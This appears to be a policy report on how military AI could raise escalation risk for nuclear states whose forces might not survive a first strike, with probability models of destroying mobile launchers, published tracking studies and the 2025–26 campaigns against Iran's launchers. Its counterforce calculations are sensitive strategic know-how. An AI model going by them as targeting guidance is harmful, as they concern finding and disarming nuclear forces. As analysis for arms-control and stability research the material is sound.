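# AI and escalation risk in nuclear states whose retaliatory forces could be destroyed first

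## Nuclear retaliation and the states whose forces might not survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would survive the attack. Nine states have nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads, spread across silos, submarines and bombers, and neither can expect to destroy the other's force before it fires. Several smaller nuclear powers cannot count on their forces surviving in the same way. North Korea is the clearest example, and Pakistan and India have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its weapons has reasons to act early, and artificial intelligence (AI) could increase that fear or mislead the people who act on it.

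A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or command before the opponent can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by whatever forces survive. Survivability is the chance that enough weapons, and the means to order their use, outlast a first strike. How many weapons are enough depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, and they can be nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, their annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten as many as ten silos. An attacker with such missiles can destroy more missiles than it uses.

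States protect their weapons by hardening or hiding them. A silo, which is a reinforced underground launch tube, can withstand a near miss, but its location is known. A mobile launcher, or transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It has little armour and survives by moving and hiding, so the main difficulty in attacking it is finding it. Missile submarines hide in the ocean, and France, Russia, Britain and the United States adopted them early because they were hard to reach in a surprise attack. This protection holds only while the submarine is at sea, with warheads aboard and some way of receiving orders.

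Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is eroding the protection that hardening and concealment give to nuclear forces. According to the outline of a lecture by Lieber at King's College London, greater accuracy defeats hardening and better remote sensing defeats concealment. By contrast, Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) introduced a set of studies of mobile missiles, submarines and command systems whose evidence indicates that American prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining". That finding does not extend to a state with a small force and little room to hide it.

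Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it thinks war is likely. Vulnerable forces weaken it because the stronger side sees a chance to disarm its opponent and the weaker side sees a reason to fire before it loses the ability to. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the optimists' view that a vulnerable arsenal still deters very well, because even a small probability of nuclear retaliation is more than most attackers would risk. This is a good argument about the attacker, but it is less reassuring about the defender, who cannot be sure that the attacker reasons this way and may have only minutes or hours to decide.

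### Three ways to lose the ability to retaliate

The most obvious way to prevent a state from retaliating is to find its nuclear weapons and destroy them. The attacker must find most of the force at about the same time, keep track of it, and hit it before it moves or fires.

A force can also survive intact but receive no orders. Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and communications through which a state orders, carries out or prevents nuclear use. It has to ensure that weapons fire when the legitimate authority gives the order and at no other time. An attacker who destroys transmitters and cables, jams radio links or breaks into computer networks may leave crews with working missiles but no valid order to launch them.

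Third, the attacker can try to kill or cut off the leaders who can order nuclear use, which is called a decapitation strike. Its effect depends on how the state assigns that authority. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) reports that one leader can decide alone in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require the agreement of a collective body. If one person holds the authority and no successor is ready, that person's death could prevent the whole force from being used.

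Remedies for one weakness tend to worsen another. Scattering launchers across the countryside makes them harder to find, but also makes it harder to get orders to them. Storing warheads away from missiles guards against theft and unauthorised use, but in a crisis soldiers must move the warheads and fit them to the missiles, and an opponent may see the convoys. If commanders in the field can fire without orders from the capital, killing the leader achieves less, but a launch that no leader wanted becomes more likely.

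### Which states are exposed, and to whom

A nuclear force's vulnerability to a first strike depends on how many weapons an opponent would have to find, how hard they are to find, and how capable that opponent is. The number of warheads alone is a poor guide. Britain has about 225, not many more than India's 190, but Britain's policy is to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, while India's submarine force is only beginning such patrols.

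The estimates below are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026. The current version of the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the same totals, but largely the same analysts produce both, so the match is not an independent check. The figures for secretive states are rough.

| State | Estimated warheads | Usual condition in peacetime | Exposure to a first strike |
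|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About 60 assembled | None counted as deployed | High, to the United States and its ally South Korea |
| Pakistan | About 170 | Stored apart from missiles | Partial, chiefly to India |
| India | About 190 | Nearly all stored apart from missiles; perhaps 12 at times on one submarine | Chiefly to China |
| China | About 620 | Mostly in storage; perhaps 34 deployed | Much lower than before its build-up |
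| Israel | About 90 | Undisclosed | Too little information to place |

North Korea has the smallest arsenal and faces the strongest opponent. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, long-range conventional weapons, and a large fleet of reconnaissance satellites and aircraft. South Korea adds missiles at close range. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI-assisted counterforce to threaten smaller, less varied forces more than large arsenals, and they list North Korea, Pakistan and India as states with such forces.

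North Korea's nuclear forces may be getting harder to destroy in a first strike. The country has enough fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for at least 90 weapons, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that production is accelerating. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* describes growing capacity to make both materials. In 2025 North Korea showed a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20, though it had not flown by January 2026. Solid-fuelled missiles are more likely to survive because crews do not have to fuel them in the open before launch.

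Pakistan has a larger force and well-established land-based missiles and aircraft. Its sea-based weapons are still in development and testing, so it lacks the protection that a working submarine force would offer. Kristensen and colleagues believe that Pakistan keeps all its warheads in central storage, mostly in the south of the country. Pakistan has reason to worry about its deterrent because in May 2025 India carried out conventional strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases that, in Kristensen and Korda's assessment, probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

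India's nuclear forces are more exposed to China than to Pakistan. China has over three times as many warheads as India and far more long-range missiles. India operates three missile submarines, the third reportedly commissioned in April 2026, and expects a fourth in 2027. The first submarine carries only short-range missiles. The longer-range K-4, which could threaten China from safer waters, probably needs more tests before it is fully operational. India is beginning to develop a secure second-strike capability, but for now most of its weapons remain on land, where Chinese missiles can reach them.

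For decades analysts counted China among the vulnerable states because it had a small force, kept its warheads separate from its missiles, and faced an opponent with a much larger arsenal. Chernavskikh and Palayer think worry about American conventional weapons is probably one cause of its build-up. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. By the US Defense Department's count, it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and it has six missile submarines that make near-continuous patrols. The department also reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If that is right, China could fire its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads arrived. These changes are consistent with Glaser's conclusion about declining American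 prospects. But part of China's added security comes from being ready to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous than it would be if China had to wait for the first explosion.

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. It has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, and the estimate that it has 90 is based on its number of delivery vehicles and on American intelligence judgements. Kristensen and colleagues call it the most opaque of the nuclear-armed states. Any judgement about whether its weapons would survive a first strike would be a guess without reliable information on where they are, how Israel would disperse them and who can order their use.

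### The kinds of military AI that matter

Nuclear systems have used computers since the 1960s, and most of those systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, distinguishes this older automation from machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from data. Machine learning can handle material too varied for written rules, such as millions of satellite images. It can also fail badly when a situation differs from its training data, and no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists to train it on.

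Image and signal recognition uses AI programs to pick out an object or event in sensor data, such as a missile vehicle in a radar image, a submarine's sound against the noise of the sea, or the heat of a rocket engine. Data fusion combines several sources into one estimate. A blurred image, an intercepted radio signal and a record of road traffic may each reveal little, but together they narrow down where a launcher could be. Defenders can also use both techniques to confirm or reject a warning of attack.

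Decision-support systems organise information for commanders. Chernavskikh and Palayer divide their functions into describing a situation, predicting what may follow and recommending what to do. The predictions are most reliable when physics determines the outcome, such as where a missile will land. They are much less reliable about an adversary's intentions, which are what a leader in a nuclear crisis most needs to know.

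Language models increasingly serve as the interface to such systems, where they can summarise intelligence reports or draft options in ordinary prose. Their fluency is itself a hazard, because an operator who can converse with a system may think it understands more than it does.

Autonomous vehicles are aircraft, boats and underwater craft that steer themselves for some or all of a mission. An opponent could use them to watch roads or follow submarines for longer than a crew could, or to strike what they find. A few states may also put nuclear weapons on them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously.

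Cyber tools are programs for breaking into, spying on or disabling computer networks. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the journal roundtable that includes Horowitz's essay, describes cyberweapons as closer than AI to full military use. AI can help intruders find flaws in software, but it also gives them something new to attack, because corrupted data can lead a model to misjudge a threat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, and one of the main risks it drew from their answers was AI-enabled attack on the people responsible for nuclear forces.

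It is hard to establish how much AI has entered nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that the working assumption is that it supports maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, but not launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in 2026 that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that could launch weapons on its own. For vulnerable states, ordinary military uses of AI may matter more, because a conventional force that gets better at finding trucks also gets better at finding trucks that carry nuclear missiles, whether or not anyone intended it.

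### From AI to escalation

The first route to escalation is an adversary's improved ability to find a small nuclear force. If recognition software, data fusion and autonomous vehicles let an adversary locate more of the force, that adversary may grow bolder, and the owner may conclude that it must use its weapons or lose them. Even if the search fails, a government that believes its launchers are visible has the same reason to hurry. This creates a risk of inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes an action without expecting the other to see it as a nuclear threat. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field missile systems that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An attacker hunting for conventional missiles in any of these countries could unintentionally destroy part of that country's nuclear deterrent.

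A second route lies in what the vulnerable state does to protect itself. It can disperse its launchers early in a crisis or fit warheads sooner. It can also loosen control over launch, by one of three arrangements that differ in who decides and when:

- Delegation gives military commanders discretion over how to carry out nuclear use after the leader has decided on it.
- Pre-delegation gives commanders authority in advance to launch if stated conditions are met, for example if the capital falls silent after an attack.
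- Automated launch is a system that sends launch orders when set conditions are met, with no human decision at that moment.

Horowitz expects states that are less confident in their second strike to take greater risks with AI. Each arrangement makes a decapitation strike less attractive to an attacker, but the last two also remove a point at which a leader could notice a mistake.

The third route is error. Sensors can register a harmless event as a launch, an intruder can feed false data into a warning network, and a decision-support system can present ambiguous movements as aggressive. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement, makes such errors harder to catch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that commanders under pressure may choose from the options an algorithm has generated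 and overlook others. The stronger side can make these mistakes as easily as the weaker one. An American or Indian commander who wrongly believes that an opponent is preparing to fire may attack first, and a North Korean or Pakistani leader who wrongly believes that such an attack has begun may have very little time to discover the mistake.

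## How to estimate whether a retaliatory force would survive

To destroy one mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps: find an object that could be the launcher, identify it correctly, track it until the attack, get a weapon to it in time, and destroy it when the weapon arrives. The launcher survives if any step fails, so the chance of destroying it, q, is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An attacker with a 95% chance at every step has only a 77% chance of destroying the launcher. It needs about 99% at every step to reach q = 0.95, and about 99.8% to reach q = 0.99.

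In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers failed at identification. Coalition forces made roughly 1,500 air strikes on the launchers in 43 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), a paper for an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty, but the official survey of the air campaign could not confirm any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors. American forces prepared a far more thorough search for the 2003 invasion, but no Scuds appeared, so it was never tested.

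Firing more weapons improves only the last steps of an attack, after the target has been located. Lieber and Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center policy brief on their research, that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. If each miss is independent of the others, two modern warheads have a 99% chance of destroying the silo, while an attacker in 1985 would have needed about 49 for the same chance. This improvement matters less against a mobile launcher than against a silo, whose location is known, because even a hundred accurate warheads leave the launcher intact if they are aimed at the wrong truck.

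### From one launcher to the whole force

Suppose a state has N launchers, and an attacker has a probability q of destroying each one, independent of the outcome for the others. The chance of destroying all of them is q^N, and the expected number of survivors is N(1 − q). The table gives results for 10 launchers and for 60. Sixty is the estimated number of North Korea's assembled warheads, so that example makes the simplifying assumption that each warhead has its own launcher.

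| Chance of destroying each launcher (q) | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 60 | Expected survivors out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | Under 0.001% | 12 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 94% | 0.06 |

At q = 0.95, the attacker has about a 5% chance of destroying all 60 launchers and should expect three to survive. At q = 0.99, its chance of destroying them all is about 55%, with 0.6 expected survivors. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need q slightly above 0.999. The size of the force matters as much as the quality of the search. An attacker with q = 0.95 would probably disarm a state with ten launchers but would almost certainly fail against one with sixty. Lieber and Press think deep cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous because they leave an attacker with fewer targets.

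An attacker would also need evidence for its estimate of q. To be 95% confident that q is at least 0.99, it would need about 300 consecutive successes in realistic conditions against crews doing their best to hide. No state has such a record. Loss similarly argues that software for recognising launchers in images could be validated only by using it in the field, which risks nuclear war.

The formula also covers only the launchers that the attacker knows about. If the attacker has missed one, q for that launcher is close to zero, and tracking the other 59 extremely well cannot make the attack a complete success. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013), a study of China's nuclear strategy, puts not knowing how many launchers there are or where they are first among the reasons an attacker may doubt its plan. China long kept the number of its missiles secret to create this doubt.

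Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. Suppose each launcher carries one missile and interceptors stop half of the surviving missiles. At q = 0.95, the chance that none of the 60 missiles gets through rises from 5% to about 22%. Interceptors therefore help an attacker most when its first strike has already destroyed nearly all the launchers.

### When launchers share the same fate

Launchers' chances of survival are rarely independent. Wu notes that states with weaker forces usually keep mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime, sometimes underground, where an attacker could trap them by collapsing the entrances. Suppose 60 launchers are split evenly among six tunnels, and an attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each tunnel. It then has a 74% chance of disarming the whole force, compared with 5% if the launchers were scattered and it had a 95% chance of destroying each one. The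 expected number of survivors is three in both cases, but in the tunnel case the attacker usually disables every launcher and otherwise leaves at least ten.

A breakthrough in sensing could expose launchers many kilometres apart at the same time. Suppose a new method has a 95% chance of exposing every launcher and a 5% chance of exposing none, and the attacker destroys every launcher it can see. Each launcher still faces q = 0.95, and the expected number of survivors is still three. But the attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying all 60 launchers and a 5% chance of destroying none. A defender that relies on one kind of concealment for its whole force runs this risk.

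Shared weaknesses can also hurt the attacker. Suppose its planners assume their sensors will work as expected and calculate q = 0.99, but overlook a one-in-five chance that jamming, bad weather or unfamiliar decoys will reduce q to 0.5 for every launcher. Accounting for that risk lowers the chance of complete success from 55% to 44% and raises the expected number of surviving launchers from 0.6 to about 6.5. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) identifies satellite radar as a likely weak point of this kind. Optical satellites cannot follow vehicles at night or through cloud, so at those times the search for the whole force would depend on radar alone and would fail if the radar were defeated.

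Communications failures can help either the attacker or the defender. If the attack has a 30% chance of silencing the defender's command network, the chance that no retaliation follows rises from 5% to about 33% at q = 0.95, even though three launchers will probably survive. A fault in the attacker's own network makes retaliation more likely, because every aim point goes out of date at the same time.

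### How delay enlarges the search area

A sighting becomes less useful as soon as the launcher drives away. At 30 km/h, a launcher can travel 10 km in 20 minutes. If it can cross open ground in any direction, it may then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. This area grows with the square of the delay between the last reliable sighting and the weapon's landing, so it is about 79 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 1,257 after 40. The delay includes the time needed to transmit and interpret the image, decide whether to strike, and fly the weapon to the target. AI could shorten the time analysts spend on images.

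Heavy launchers mostly keep to roads, which considerably reduces the area to search. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) used China's average of 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre. At that density, the 314 square kilometres contain only about 53 km of road.

An attacker with enough nuclear warheads can destroy a mobile launcher without knowing exactly where it is, by covering all of the road it could be on. Li calculated how many warheads this would take per launcher if the attacker knew where each launcher was when the attacking missiles took off. Li assumed a missile flight of 14 minutes and a 100-kiloton warhead that destroys launchers within 2.875 km. For a launcher moving at 20 km/h, 2 warheads would be enough at average road density and 4 where the road network is very dense. At 40 km/h it would take 8 and 16, and at 90 km/h, which is barely practical for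 such a vehicle, 40 and 80. China was then expected to have about twenty of these mobile missiles, and the United States had 1,632 warheads of this one type on its submarines. Li concluded that movement alone would not save the force, and that the launchers would survive only if the United States did not know where they had started.

The same method gives about nine warheads for each launcher in the 20-minute example, or more than 500 for a force of 60. The United States has that many, but using them would mean hundreds of nuclear explosions on the same peninsula as a US ally. Conventional weapons would avoid that but need much better information about where each launcher is. If each conventional warhead disabled any launcher within 50 metres, covering 53 km of road to destroy a single launcher would take more than 500 warheads. A conventional attack on mobile launchers therefore depends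 on nearly continuous tracking.

### Published estimates of tracking and survival

Lieber and Press supported their claim that concealment is failing by estimating how well satellites and drones could watch North Korea's road network. Loss reports that, in their analysis, twenty radar satellites could see at least 90% of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones watching from outside the country and four flying over it would continuously cover about 97% of the roads.

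The 97% describes only the first of the five steps. If every later step always succeeded and launchers were spread at random over the roads, q would be 0.97, which gives a 16% chance of destroying all 60 launchers and about two expected survivors. The real q could be higher, because an analyst who sees a launcher leave a known base has a starting point for tracking it, and because the calculation leaves out other sensors. It could also be much lower, because Lieber and Press assumed that every launcher in view is recognised as one, an assumption Loss criticises, and because North Korean crews would look for roads that the drones could not see.

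Gaps between satellite passes also make mobile launchers harder to track. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, doubt that passes 24 minutes apart, even with drones, would allow real-time tracking of launchers whose crews hide and use decoys. In 24 minutes, a launcher moving at 30 km/h can travel 12 km and reach any point in an area of about 450 square kilometres. The Stanton Foundation proposal adds that crews can predict when a satellite will pass. They can hide while it is overhead and drive between passes, and after a few such moves the attacker no longer knows even roughly where the launcher is.

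*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models this problem in the most detail. MacDonald designed sets of radar satellites and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a scenario many times with random variations, to estimate how often they would detect mobile launchers. A second model represented the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position. A third calculated how to use weapons to cover the areas where launchers might be, both for an opponent about as strong as the attacker and for a weaker one. Tracking the launchers would require 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and judged radar satellites unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

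Some of Li's earlier figures help explain why so many satellites are necessary. In the 21-satellite system Li examined, each satellite could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over, so following one launcher for a day would take about 110 handovers. Even if each handover had a 99% chance of success, the system would still be tracking the launcher after a day only about a third of the time, unless it could find lost launchers again. Li also estimated that the radar would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher on a road beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees.

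MacDonald's work is better evidence on whether satellites alone can track an entire force, because it models the tracking that Lieber and Press largely assumed. It does not settle the Korean case, because North Korea is small and drones and ground sensors could fill gaps that satellites leave. MacDonald's cost estimate may also become too high. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to make military hardware up to ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would bring the cost of MacDonald's satellites down to tens of billions of dollars, though cheaper radar satellites would still be vulnerable to jamming and decoys.

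In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) examines what would remain of a retaliatory force after an attack, while the other studies examine whether an attacker could find the launchers. Wu built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three years, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu inferred that Chinese leaders had a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar on the same model, Wu connects that standard with a preference for political control rather than survivability and with trust in the taboo against nuclear use.

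China has since built a much larger force, so these results are of little use for judging its position today. They matter for North Korea and Pakistan because China lived for decades with a force that might not have survived an attack. Its small arsenal may not be the reason it was not attacked, since perhaps neither superpower wanted such a war. Chinese leaders may also have tolerated the risk because they could not yet afford to remove it.

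### How many survivors are enough to deter

The chance of destroying every launcher is the right measure only if one surviving weapon is enough to deter. American planners once used a far higher standard. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter 2016) describes how Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense in the early 1960s, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Officials calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Later estimates that included fire as well as blast put the number needed to kill 20% of the population at 70 for the Soviet Union and 40 for the United States.

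According to Glaser and Fetter, McNamara's threshold mainly marked the point beyond which extra warheads would add little destruction. It was not a finding about what Soviet leaders feared. Loss, by contrast, argues that even one warhead could do unacceptable damage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1983 that an attacker would have to destroy very nearly 100% of the other side's weapons to be safe.

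The choice of threshold changes the result more than most improvements in sensors would. With 60 launchers and q = 0.95, the attacker has a 5% chance that none survives and a 65% chance that no more than three do, so an attack that looks reckless to a government unwilling to lose one city could look favorable to a government willing to lose three. It is hard to imagine an American president knowingly accepting the loss of three cities over a dispute with North Korea. But a president who believed that North Korea was about to fire anyway would compare three missiles with sixty, and might attack.

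Wu asks how likely retaliation must be to deter an attacker. The chance that an attacker will suffer retaliation, called "first strike uncertainty", equals 1 − q^N under the independence assumption. Wu cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but America's European allies needed 95% to feel safe. With 60 launchers and q = 0.99, the chance that at least one survives is still 45%, which is nine times what Healey thought necessary to deter an attacker but less than half of what he thought allies needed to feel safe.

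Wu argues that an attacker's uncertainty must reach some minimum before it deters. Wu points to the Soviet Union's nuclear threats against China in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons but few reliable means of delivering them. The historical record cannot show exactly how much uncertainty is needed.

### Actual and perceived vulnerability

A force's actual vulnerability depends on the true values of q and N, which nobody can measure before an attack. In a crisis, governments act on perceived vulnerability, which depends on what they believe those values are. Suppose the true value of q against 60 launchers is 0.80, so that about 12 would survive. If the owner believes that q is 0.99, it will think an attack is more likely than not to destroy all 60. An attacker with the same belief will see the same odds of success, although the true chance is close to zero.

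Wu argues that misperceptions can make a crisis safer. Each side knows its own weaknesses but has to guess at the other's, so both tend to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate and hold back. China's history fits this pattern. According to Wu, the United States and the Soviet Union began to credit China with some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the DF-3 missile. Chinese leaders were not confident of that ability until the mid-1980s, when their missile units could launch without outside help. Foreign governments could not see that the units had needed help before then, and probably assumed that deployed missiles worked.

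Assuming the worst can also frighten the weaker side. A North Korean commander can see that the United States has launched more satellites but, unlike an American commander, doesn't know how often the radar loses a truck, and so may reasonably plan as if all the satellites work.

New evidence can shift these beliefs without changing the underlying numbers much. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) judged that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to recognise the threat from better tracking, and warned that the mere perception that small forces would not survive could have far-reaching consequences. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew about 7,000 miles to strike underground facilities in Iran. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, connect this attack to North Korea, whose underground facility programme US intelligence calls the largest and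 most fortified in the world. The strike showed that the United States can reach and hit buried sites whose location it knows. Kim Jong Un may also take it as evidence that American forces can find a launcher that has left its tunnel, although the strike did not test that.

Beliefs about future technology can matter too. If governments think AI will eventually expose their nuclear forces, Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning, years before any rival has the satellites and interceptors to disarm them.

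## What AI adds to the search for mobile missiles and submarines

AI can shorten the time between photographing a launcher and spotting it in the image. Satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can study, so a picture of a launcher may go unseen for hours, and by then the launcher may have moved. Recognition software can check each image as it arrives, discard those that show no possible launcher and send the rest to an analyst.

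Synthetic aperture radar satellites build images from the echoes of their own radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most of these satellites once could not image moving objects, but that better signal processing now lets even commercial ones image a moving truck. A drone can watch a single road for hours, though air defences may shoot it down. Data fusion can match a radar detection of a large vehicle under cloud with a later optical image that shows the type of vehicle. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that crews who once relied on darkness, weather or camouflage must now defeat several kinds of sensor at once.

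Launchers are rare, so even an accurate program can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 60 launchers share the roads with 100,000 trucks, and the program recognises 95% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the trucks. It will flag 57 launchers and about 1,000 trucks, so only about one alert in nineteen is a launcher. Now suppose the attacker checks every alert with a second sensor that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. The false alerts fall to about ten, but the number of launchers missed rises from three to six. A good decoy would undo much of the benefit, because it could fool both sensors.

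Faster identification also shrinks the area an attacker has to cover. But the launcher can still drive away while the attacker's missile is in flight, so the attacker must either cover a wider area or keep tracking the launcher and redirect the missile.

### Measured results

In an early experiment in 2017, Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to recognise surface-to-air missile sites, then ran it on satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Analysts who reviewed the locations it flagged took an average of 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours for a search by eye, and were about as accurate, at roughly 90%. Those sites stayed in one place and many had a distinctive layout, which made them much easier to find than a mobile launcher that spends most of its time in a tunnel.

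The public figures for newer military systems mostly describe how quickly staff can work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that in a US Army demonstration, 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Maven is software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a US Air Force commander credited AI with cutting the time it took to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

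These gains are large, but they were reported by the organisations that use the software, and neither figure measures how often the software misses a hidden launcher or mistakes a truck for one. Horowitz considers the evidence too thin to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. For launcher hunting, recent wars are a better guide than the published experiments.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

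The coalition's search for Iraqi Scuds in 1991 produced no confirmed kills. Iran's launchers have since faced attackers with much better sensors, first in June 2025 and again from February 2026.

On the fourth day of the 2025 war, Israel announced that it had hit 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force (Long War Journal, *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure*, 2025). Israel also reported striking 20 missiles in one night before Iran could fire them. Its forces had unusually good conditions for the search. They quickly gained control of the air over relevant parts of Iran and lost no crewed aircraft (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, 2026). Drones carried out more than 500 strikes and interdictions inside the country (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising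 Lion*, 2025).

The figure of 120 remains an Israeli claim, and it implies that Iran had about 360 launchers before the 2025 war. By March 2026, the estimate of Iran's force before the second war was 470, according to the Times of Israel article *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*. Iran may have built launchers very quickly in the eight months between the wars, or it may have had more in 2025 than Israel knew about, in which case Israel overestimated the share it had destroyed.

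The gap between claimed and confirmed losses was wider in 2026. Israel's chief of staff said the opening phase had destroyed more than 60% of Iran's missile launchers (The Media Line, *80% of Iran's Air Defense Systems, 60% of Its Missile Launchers*). In late March, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States could be certain of having destroyed only about a third of Iran's missiles, and that bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third.

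A week later, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence believed about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officials put the operational share at 20–25%. Much of the difference came from launchers trapped in tunnels, which Israel left out of its count and the American total may have included. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong".

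By early May the American estimate of surviving launchers had risen. *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer, reported classified assessments that Iran still fielded about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (Secretary of Defense Rock, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of a CIA estimate of 75%. The White House rejected suggestions that Iran had recovered its strength. It is unclear why the estimate rose. Iran may have dug out or repaired launchers that analysts had counted as lost, or the analysts may have corrected a mistake.

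If more than five weeks of bombing destroyed about 30% of Iran's launchers, the chance of destroying each one was roughly 0.3. An attacker trying to disarm a state with 60 launchers would need a chance above 0.99 for each. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was not trying to destroy every launcher at once. It sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites, partly to save its limited stock of bunker-busting bombs for possible wars with North Korea and China. Nuclear weapons could do far more damage to such sites. Iran is also about fourteen times the size of North Korea, which gives its crews more room to hide.

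The strikes reduced Iran's rate of fire. American officials said that its missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90%, although about half its launchers were still intact. Crews in a blocked tunnel cannot fire until they clear the entrance. Such a delay would give an attacker facing nuclear missiles more time to search for them, but the remaining 10% of attacks could still be catastrophic.

### What AI contributed in Iran

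The United States used AI extensively in the 2026 campaign. The Washington Institute reports that Maven combined hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude adding a layer of reasoning. Anduril's Lattice system integrated sensor data. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

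None of these accounts gives the number of launchers that AI helped to find. The number of targets struck is a poor substitute because it includes buildings, air defences and other stationary targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that by July the American commander had told Washington the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Two months earlier, American intelligence believed that most of Iran's launchers were still usable. The military could therefore run short of known targets while much of the missile force survived.

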